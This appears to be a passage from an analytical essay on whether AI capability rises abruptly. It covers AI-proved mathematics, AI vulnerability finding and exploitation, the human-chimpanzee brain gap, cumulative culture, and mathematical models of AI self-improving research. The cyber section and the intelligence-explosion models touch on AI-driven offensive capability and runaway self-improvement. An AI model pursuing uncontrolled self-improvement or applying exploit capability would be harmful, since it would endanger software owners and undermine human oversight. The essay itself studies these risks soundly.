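A new mathematical method would probably produce solutions clustered in the fields where it applies. The October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, and only 21 per cent are counterexamples, which a better search technique might produce in bulk. Some of the proofs combine existing tools in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This evidence fits a general rise in capability better than a single new mathematical method, but it does not rule out a new method of training AI, which could raise success in every field at once.

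The best test would be to give older models the same 4,000 problems and the same budget. If they solved almost as many, the burst would be due more to effort than to capability. If each generation solved somewhat more than the last, the most likely explanation would be steady progress through a dense group of problems. A sudden rise between one generation and the next would suggest a jump in capability.

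Counting only complete solutions also makes progress look more abrupt than it was. The function that governs how prime numbers are distributed has zeros in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these all lie on the strip's centre line. In the October release, OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Nobody had previously excluded a band of any fixed width. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis. A list of solved problems would include only the November proof, although the October result was itself a large advance.

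Solving a famous problem may have little immediate practical effect. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, whose running time grows with *n* log^0.9999999999999 *n* instead of *n* log *n*. It settles the yes-or-no question of whether any algorithm could beat *n* log *n*, but for a billion data points it lowers the value of that formula by less than a trillionth. Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

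### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In software security, too, the size of a jump depends on which skill is measured. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the commentator foxphilip described the model as showing "a dangerous threshold effect". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) supports this claim for one of the two skills an attacker needs, but not clearly for the other.

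Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index. Most of them test exploiting flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding unknown flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 142 per cent above their 2025 average in April, and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes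 that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview is better mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

The same five-point improvement can have a large effect when every step of a task must succeed and a small one when a single success in many attempts is enough. An exploit often requires a chain of steps that must all work. If the chain has 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90 to 95 per cent raises the chance of a working exploit from 12 to 36 per cent. A search for flaws needs only one success, and defenders can run it many times. Suppose an old model has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a particular flaw in one scan and a new model has a 10 per cent chance. After 100 independent scans, the old model would have a 99.4 per cent chance of having found the flaw, and the new one 99.997 per cent.

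Fewer false alarms help even when the number of real flaws found stays the same. If one report in ten is genuine, an engineer must check ten reports on average to find a real flaw, but only two if half are genuine. A small team with no time to check ten reports may still be able to check two and fix the flaw.

Whether better attacking tools cause more damage depends on how fast defenders respond. Suppose a firm takes 30 days to repair a flaw after it becomes public. If attackers used to need 90 days to build an exploit and now need 40, the exploit still comes too late. If they need only 20, the firm is exposed for ten days. The firm can close that gap by using AI to finish its repairs within 20 days. As in a chess match, the critical point is where the two sides are equal, so it moves when either side improves. Firms repair flaws at different speeds, so some become exposed sooner than others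 as attacks get faster, and total damage may rise gradually.

Restricting a model can give defenders a head start, but only until attackers obtain something similar. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers were already doing so through models that anyone can download. That month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks.

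*Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) counts newly published flaws that let an attacker break into internet-facing business systems without a login or a click from the victim. The count rose from about 126 per quarter in 2025 to 617 between July and September 2026. Saxe attributes the increase mainly to defenders finding more flaws. Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on securing their software, prevented mass exploitation of the flaws in their products. Elsewhere, criminals and spies exploited some flaws before the owners had repaired them.

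## What do chimpanzees, humans and differences between people show?

In a contest or on an open problem, a small gain in capability matters when it is enough to beat a rival or solve the problem. Some writers think there is also a threshold in intelligence itself, above which a slightly better mind achieves vastly more. Their main evidence is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and share an ancestor that lived only several million years ago, yet humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees use only simple tools, such as stones for cracking nuts.

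### A brain three or four times larger

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The main anatomical difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It reached that size in small steps, so no sudden change in anatomy explains why humans have achieved so much more than chimpanzees. They conclude that human ancestors crossed at least one threshold as their brains grew, and that AI systems probably can too.

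Yudkowsky concluded more cautiously in 2013 that the fourfold difference in brain size "tells us very little", because most of the differences between the two species are probably in how the brain works. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, human evolution would have taken much less time.

Yudkowsky did infer from the growth of our ancestors' brains that the returns to intelligence had not fallen off sharply, and that large gains did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less tissue, and extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. This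 is evidence for high returns but not for a threshold, because high returns can also be smooth.

AI models have already grown by much more than brains did. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the largest models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (GPT-2) to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion (GPT-4) in four years. That is roughly a thousandfold increase, or five fourfold enlargements in a row. The models improved a great deal, but no single enlargement opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. So size alone is not enough to open such a gap, at least in the range developers have tried so far.

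### What neuron counts add

Neuroscientists broadly confirm the premise about size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the human brain at three times the size of a great ape's, but the ratio depends on what one counts. The table combines whole-brain figures from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* with figures for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, from *The elephant brain in numbers* and *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The ape figures are estimates.

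| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees in the whole brain, but only twice as many in the cortex. Elephants have nearly three times as many neurons in total as humans, almost all of them in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. If the number of neurons matters for technology, it must be the number in particular parts of the brain.

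The human neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone really knows the total, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual number against criticism of the method and the small samples. For the cortex, *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had at least twice as many cortical neurons as others, a difference as large as the average one between humans and chimpanzees. Yet people at the low end speak, learn and use technology. Although part of this variation may be measurement error, it makes a threshold based only on the number of cortical neurons hard to defend.

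There is also fairly good evidence for the premise that human and chimpanzee brains share a plan. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers as that of other great apes, with the same types of cell in similar proportions, and seems to have grown by adding more units of the same kind. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the relation between brain size and number of neurons is the same in humans as in other primates, and that the human brain stands out only in its total number of neurons.

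The dispute is over the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that it holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) measured volume and found that the region's share of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, is up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while its share of the underlying white matter, which consists of connections, is 1.7 times as large. Both results can be right if humans have a similar share of neurons there but more connections between them. In that case the human brain is not just a larger chimpanzee brain, and the comparison is weaker evidence of what extra size alone can do.

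Even if every premise were true, two living species would give only two points on a curve, too few to show whether achievement jumps between them or rises steeply but smoothly. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) summarises the archaeological record, which gives more points. Human ancestors made simple stone flakes at least 2.5 million years ago and hand axes by 1.8 million years ago. Spears and dwellings with hearths appear around 300,000 years ago, and much more varied tool kits between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, followed later by farming and industry.

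This looks more like a long acceleration than a single step. Its most dramatic part also happened without any growth in the brain, so it was not a last increase in brain size that took humans from hand axes to rockets. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in the recent past.

### What evolution selected for

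The most influential reply to the argument from chimpanzees is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He accepts that humans became far more capable than chimpanzees after modest changes to the brain, but argues that this is weak evidence about AI, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, do science or build on each other's knowledge. A simple change may greatly improve a skill that evolution has not selected for, just as the first engineer to work on a car's fuel consumption may halve it in a year.

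Evolution also favours traits that help an individual reproduce now, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, however much the group may benefit later. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the beginning, so Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early and usefulness to rise more steadily.

He also says he would have changed his mind if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological aptitude. In that case, as quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the comparison would suggest that three times the computing power and a little fine-tuning could "radically expand power". His reply therefore depends on the claim that evolution was not selecting mainly for that aptitude. If it was not, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, selection for human-like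 success could have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable. Nobody can test this directly, though a long programme of selective breeding would come close.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether AI developers will avoid evolution's oversights. Neural networks now underlie every leading AI system, but researchers largely abandoned them for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers also train models on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over to other work. A useful ability that no test rewards could then go undeveloped, as culture did in chimpanzees.

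The essay puts odds on three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. It gives 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not select for culture directly; 40 per cent to the possibility that culture is of little use to animals with weaker general and social skills; and 15 per cent to the possibility that such animals cannot learn anything so complex. Either of the last two would support the case for sudden gains in AI, because an ability could become valuable or learnable only once others were in place. The odds are guesses, but they show that an informed critic can be almost evenly divided between Christiano's explanation and the other two.

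Defenders of the threshold view also reply that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a limited number of genetic changes produced a brain that can handle chemistry, law and nuclear engineering, none of which existed when that brain evolved. So small changes can have very wide effects, and an AI developer might come across such a change. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely developers are to find such a change before they find many partial substitutes for it.

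### The threshold in copying

Both sides of this argument assume that individual intelligence explains most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. AI Impacts doubts this and suggests that humans may owe their success to much better group intelligence, through innovations such as language. No one could invent a satellite alone, but people can build one because each generation keeps most of what the last one knew and adds to it, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. Chimpanzees have at least 39 local traditions in tool use, grooming and courtship, but it is hard to rule out that a single chimpanzee could have invented even the most complex of them.

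Knowledge can build up only if it is copied accurately. Suppose parents teach a technique to their children, who learn it correctly 90 per cent of the time. The technique then lasts ten generations on average. At 95 per cent it lasts 20, so halving the error rate doubles its life. This proportional effect can produce a threshold in growth. If someone improves the technique once in 15 generations on average, it leads to about 0.67 improved versions before it disappears at 90 per cent accuracy, and 1.33 at 95 per cent. Like the multiplication factor *k* in a chain reaction, this number has to be above 1 for growth to continue, so the line of improvements dies out in the first case and can keep growing in the second.

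Lewis and Laland built a computer model of this process. A group begins with two simple cultural traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invents another simple trait, combines two traits, modifies one, or loses one. More useful traits are less likely to be lost. A lower probability of loss represents more accurate copying, because traits that people copy badly do not last.

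In the model, culture accumulated only when the loss rate was 0.5 or less, and its richness jumped when the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4. This is because every step adds or removes a trait, so gains and losses balance at 0.5. At 0.6 the group gains 0.67 traits for each one it loses. At 0.4 it gains 1.5, or about 1,000 extra traits over the whole run. The loss rate explained 75 per cent of the variation in cultural richness between runs, and the rate of combination explained 30 per cent when considered separately. The rate of wholly new inventions had no detectable effect, but the model is designed so that nobody can create a complex trait from scratch, which rules out a lone genius.

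The exact value of 0.5 comes from how the model defines its steps and isn't a fact about apes. In a different simulation, from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolve readily once copying is more than 85 per cent accurate, but only if most individuals already learn from each other. If they begin by learning mostly alone, the threshold is close to 100 per cent. Lewis and Laland point out that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy, so although the models show that such a threshold is plausible, they don't show that chimpanzees are below it.

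Experiments with people support the mechanism. In these experiments, chains of participants make paper aeroplanes, hand axes or baskets, with each person learning from the one before. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the products are more likely to improve along the chain when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger. They can improve even if participants don't understand why a design works, as long as participants copy the successful ones. Pigeons' routes home also improve over successive generations as experienced birds fly with new ones, according to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*.

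This is also a threshold effect, but in how well individuals pass on skills rather than in how intelligent each one is. Two groups of equally clever animals could end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one teaches its young slightly better. Individual ability still matters. Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees would understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Better memory and reasoning may also make accurate copying possible.

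### Is that threshold behind AI?

A language model starts with much of what humans have written down, and its developers can copy the model exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both "from the get-go". If cumulative culture explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, AI therefore cannot repeat the largest jump in the biological record in the same form. Pope reaches a similar conclusion in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that humans leapt ahead when they began to pass on what each of them had learned in a lifetime, most of which had previously been lost at death, and that AI training has no comparable gap to close.

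AI models inherit human knowledge, but a copy that spends a day learning the oddities of a company's software does not automatically pass the lesson to the other copies. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may be held back by weaknesses in long-term memory and continuous learning that never held humans back, and that something may "click" once developers fix them. If they are right, AI systems have passed the threshold for receiving human culture but not the one for building their own. Until that changes, models can still accumulate discoveries more slowly, through published papers and code that later models learn from.

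Yudkowsky also considered how much could still be gained by sharing knowledge better than humans do. Humans pass on skills slowly and with many errors, so they may be only just past the threshold, while a thousand AI copies that shared everything they learned would be far beyond it. But going from no accumulation to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. He cited the printing press as evidence against this, because it improved a system of sharing that already worked and still seems to have had enormous effects. The example suggests that better sharing could bring further large gains, though these could be gradual.

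### Does extra ability keep helping at the top?

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems, because everyone in them has language and access to the same culture. They can also show whether there is a different kind of threshold, above which more ability makes no difference. A popular version of this idea is that a scientist needs an IQ of about 120, and that above this only character and luck matter.

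The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, is the best-known evidence against this idea. Researchers gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam meant for university applicants several years older, and then followed them for decades. Nearly all children in the top 1 per cent get almost everything right on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores vary widely. Those who scored in the top quarter of this group later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific work, than those in the bottom quarter.

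A later study by Matthew Makel and colleagues followed 259 children from a Duke University programme whose scores put them in about the top one in 10,000. By the age of 40, 37 per cent had a doctorate, compared with roughly 2 per cent of American adults, and 9 per cent held a patent. So ability still matters at a high level, although most of the group had neither a doctorate nor a patent. The programmes also gave many of them advanced teaching, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of ability. Neither study found a level of ability at which success suddenly became the rule.

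In ordinary jobs, the link between general mental ability and job performance is weaker and roughly linear. In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, mainly because earlier researchers had overcorrected for employers hiring from a limited range of applicants. At 0.31, a worker who scores higher than 84 per cent of colleagues on a mental ability test can expect to perform better than about 62 per cent of them.

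### Why a few scientists produce so much

Scientific output is far more unequal than this. In 1926 Alfred Lotka observed that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 scientists who publish one paper, about 25 publish two, four publish five and one publishes ten. Part of the contrast with ordinary jobs comes from measurement, since supervisors usually rate workers on a scale that stops at five or ten, while a count of papers has no upper limit.

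*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* takes Albert Einstein as the extreme case. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained the random motion of particles in a fluid, and published special relativity and *E* = *mc*². The essay argues that his brain could have been only slightly different from those of other leading physicists, and that it certainly had not received three times as much training. If so, small differences near the top of human ability produce huge differences in results. AI capabilities may then rise sharply as systems approach that level, even if the systems don't improve themselves.

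The weak point is the word "slightly". IQ only ranks people, and test-makers scale the scores to fit a bell curve, so a lead of one standard deviation near the top shows how rare a person is, not how much better that person thinks. Physical similarity doesn't show that the difference in ability is slight either. Yudkowsky observes that the mathematician John von Neumann evidently did not need a brain twice the normal size, but a small physical difference can still make a large difference to ability. Achievement might then rise only in proportion to ability.

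Science is also partly a race. One reader of the essay replied that Einstein found so much because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else, so his discoveries are almost no evidence of his absolute ability. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1905, so Einstein's lead on that problem may have been a few years, though he received most of the credit. The argument is weaker for light quanta, which most physicists rejected for more than a decade after he proposed them. Another reader suggested that evolution had never tuned human brains for abstract physics, so a chance variation could help enormously. Developers already train AI for abstract reasoning, which would leave less room for such large gains by chance.

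Luck explains only some of the inequality. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found in 2016 that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers in that person's career. But the model that fitted the data multiplied luck by a personal factor that was higher for some scientists than others and stayed stable over a career.

Early success also brings money, students and attention, which make later success easier. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) studied Dutch researchers whose applications for an early-career grant scored almost the same. Over the next eight years, those just above the cut-off received more than twice as much funding as those just below it. This is a real threshold effect, but it came from the funding rule, since the two groups were about equally able.

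The physicist William Shockley proposed a third explanation in 1957. A scientist has to choose a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a result, write it up and so on. If the chances of success at these steps multiply, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight steps produces about 26 times as much. Few people are that much better at everything, so only a few scientists produce far more than the rest.

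Shockley's explanation applies most directly to AI, because a new model often improves at many skills at once. A model that became 10 per cent better at each of eight steps would slightly more than double its output. Such a gain could look like the arrival of a genius, although the same formula would hold at every level of ability.

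## When does self-improvement fade out and when does it run away?

AI systems that do AI research can make their successors better at it, whereas Shockley's scientists could not use their papers to make themselves cleverer. The long-run outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the last and how long each one takes.

### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument as a chain of generations. People build a system slightly more intelligent than any human, that system builds one better by at least the same margin, and so on. If the margin is 10 per cent, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level after 49 generations.

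Chalmers's argument rests on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of AI system, and only for enough generations to produce systems far more intelligent than humans.

He also described how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying 1.1 by 1.05 by 1.025 and continuing without end gives about 1.21, so no successor would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process.

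Much depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Each row of this table starts with a gain of 10 per cent:

| Each gain compared with the last | Intelligence in the end (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.21 |
| 10 per cent smaller | 2.65 |
| 1 per cent smaller | about 17,000 |
| Equal | no limit |

The thesis is false in the first three rows, but in the third the machines still end up far beyond humans. Intelligence can grow without limit even if the gains shrink towards zero. This happens if each generation's percentage gain is 10 divided by its number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent and so on), although intelligence then takes more than 600 generations to double.

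The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that his argument defines each step as at least as large as the first, so the objection works only if the proportionality thesis is false. He added that McDermott's arithmetic gives no reason to think it is. Chalmers called the thesis "the key issue" and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

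Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. The example shows at most that the thesis held once. Chalmers also concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

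### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky frames the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do as a result of the thinking it puts in. The AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power, run faster or find better algorithms. This framing is broader than Chalmers's, which counts a gain in speed separately from a gain in intelligence.

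In the case he calls a "fizzle", an AI's gain in ability is only the natural logarithm of the work it does on itself. An AI that does 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units of ability. If it adds these to its effort and tries again, the total gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. People who expect a fizzle point out that the number of possible solutions to a problem often grows exponentially with its size, so a slightly better answer takes far more searching.

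Yudkowsky offers human evolution as a counterexample to logarithmic returns. If returns were logarithmic, each similar advance should have taken many times longer than the one before, but getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection, which does not become more effective as brains improve. He wanted each side to write down its assumed curve of returns so that historical evidence could rule some out. Economists' models of research provide such curves.

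### An equation with three regimes

The usual starting point, as Ord explains, is an equation that links the speed of improvement to the level already reached:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*p*.

*A* is a measure of the AI's capability, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *c* is a constant. The growth exponent *p* determines how strongly the present level of capability affects that speed. (It is unrelated to the probability *p* of getting one step of a task right.) Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of growth, *c* × *A*^(*p*−1). As *A* rises, this rate falls if *p* is below 1, stays the same if *p* is 1, and rises if *p* is above 1.

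Suppose *A* starts at 1 and is initially growing at a rate of 100 per cent a year.

| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | – |

With *p* = 1 the growth is exponential. With *p* = 1.5 it follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that corresponds to *p* = 2, which Chalmers calls a "speed explosion". Machines that design computers double their own speed after two years of work. They then work twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

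Below 1, only the percentage rate fades. Capability itself eventually passes any level, unlike in Chalmers's series that stops at 1.21.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. If a model projects an infinite value at some date, something outside the model must take over before then. As a warning, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. The actual figure is a little over eight billion. A hyperbola can still describe part of a process well, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve. If the limit is far away, that part may cover an enormous range of capability.

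The three regimes also depend on assuming that the speed of improvement is a simple power of *A*. Ord shows that if the speed is instead *A* × log *A*, growth outruns every exponential but does not reach infinity in a finite time. Starting from 2, *A* is about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number. Ord regards such cases as a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth.

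### Where the exponent comes from

The equation does not explain why *p* has a particular value. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the reasoning with a toy model in which AI does all the research and the amount of computing hardware is fixed. At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. Later doublings need more papers because the easy improvements come first.

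| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, case A | Months | Papers needed, case B | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. In case A, the number of papers needed triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In case B, the number needed rises by only half, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If the number needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

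Eth and Davidson describe this balance with a number called the returns to research, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, *r* is about 0.6 in case A and 1.7 in case B.

Most recent work derives the same result from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = constant × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

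Here *A* is the level of technology and *L* the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is 0.6 they make only 52 per cent more, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, each doubling of *A* lowers its percentage growth rate by 29 per cent for the same amount of research labour.

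If the number of human researchers stays constant, *L* does not change and the growth exponent is 1 − *β*, so progress slows in percentage terms whenever *β* is above zero. Humans have kept up the pace of research by adding researchers.

Automation changes this by tying the workforce to the technology. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, so a fixed stock of hardware can run twice as many. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

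d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = constant × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

The growth exponent is therefore *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, when the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the extra difficulty of the next one.

In this model *r* equals *λ*/*β*, a ratio that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Because *p* − 1 = *β* × (*r* − 1), *p* and *r* cross 1 together, but their values can otherwise differ. With *β* = 0.5, for example, an *r* of 1.2 corresponds to a *p* of 1.1. The notation can be confusing because Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *p*, while Eth and Davidson use it for *λ*/*β*.

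The step from software to labour assumes proportionality, like Chalmers's argument. The assumption is safe for the efficiency of running AI systems, where it is simple arithmetic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also apply it to the efficiency of training AI systems, but call it "potentially questionable" there. More efficient training produces better researchers rather than more researchers, and the assumption could overstate or understate the effect. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, in which case gains in quality are worth more than the model allows.

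Ord remarks that a model of efficiency describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also choose to make itself more intelligent whenever that worked better. Even so, a workforce that grows in full proportion to *A* is not enough for acceleration. In case A, the number of researchers doubles with every doubling of efficiency, and progress still slows down.

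### Ten doublings on either side of the threshold

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if the returns, *r*, are above 1 and slow down if they are below 1. For example, if *β* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, then *λ* is 0.6 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If *r* is 0.8 instead, then *λ* is 0.4 and each takes 1.07 times as long. *T* is the length of the first doubling.

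| *r* | *p* | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 50 doublings | Improvement after a time of 10*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 13.9*T* | 432*T* | 220-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 11.7*T* | 132*T* | 420-fold |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10*T* | 50*T* | 1,024-fold |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 8.6*T* | 24*T* | 4,100-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 7.5*T* | 14.5*T* | 65,000-fold |

The top and bottom rows differ sharply in the long run. With *r* = 1.2 the model reaches infinity after 14.9*T*, while with *r* = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last. But the first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take 7.5*T* with *r* = 1.2 and 13.9*T* with *r* = 0.8, a difference of less than a factor of two. If *T* is three months, they take about 22 and 42 months.

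Each rise of 0.1 in *r* shortens the time for ten doublings by between 13 and 16 per cent, including the rises just below and just above 1. The time for any finite number of doublings changes smoothly as *r* passes 1, so the sharp threshold in theory becomes visible only when the process runs for long enough, as the column for 50 doublings shows.

The last column is less reassuring. A modest difference in speed compounds, so that capability on a particular date differs nearly 300-fold between the top and bottom rows. This gap widens steeply but smoothly, with no break at 1, and rivals or regulators who face it may not care that it lacks a threshold.

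The early rounds look much alike in both cases, as they do in chain reactions just below and just above the threshold. The second doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the first in the case that runs away and 7 per cent more in the case that fades out, and errors in measuring software progress could easily hide that difference.

The starting speed can matter as much as the returns. Halving *T* lets the process with *r* = 0.8 complete ten doublings in 7.0 times the original *T*, sooner than the process with *r* = 1.2 at the old speed. Eth and Davidson make a similar point with an *r* of 0.7 and no loss from duplicated work. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think the best AI systems now improve roughly this fast from better software and more hardware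 together. With an *r* of 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he has doubts about what happens afterwards. He argues that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The remaining fish are harder to catch even if AI does the fishing, and even a slow decline in the returns to research becomes very large over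 many rounds of self-improvement.

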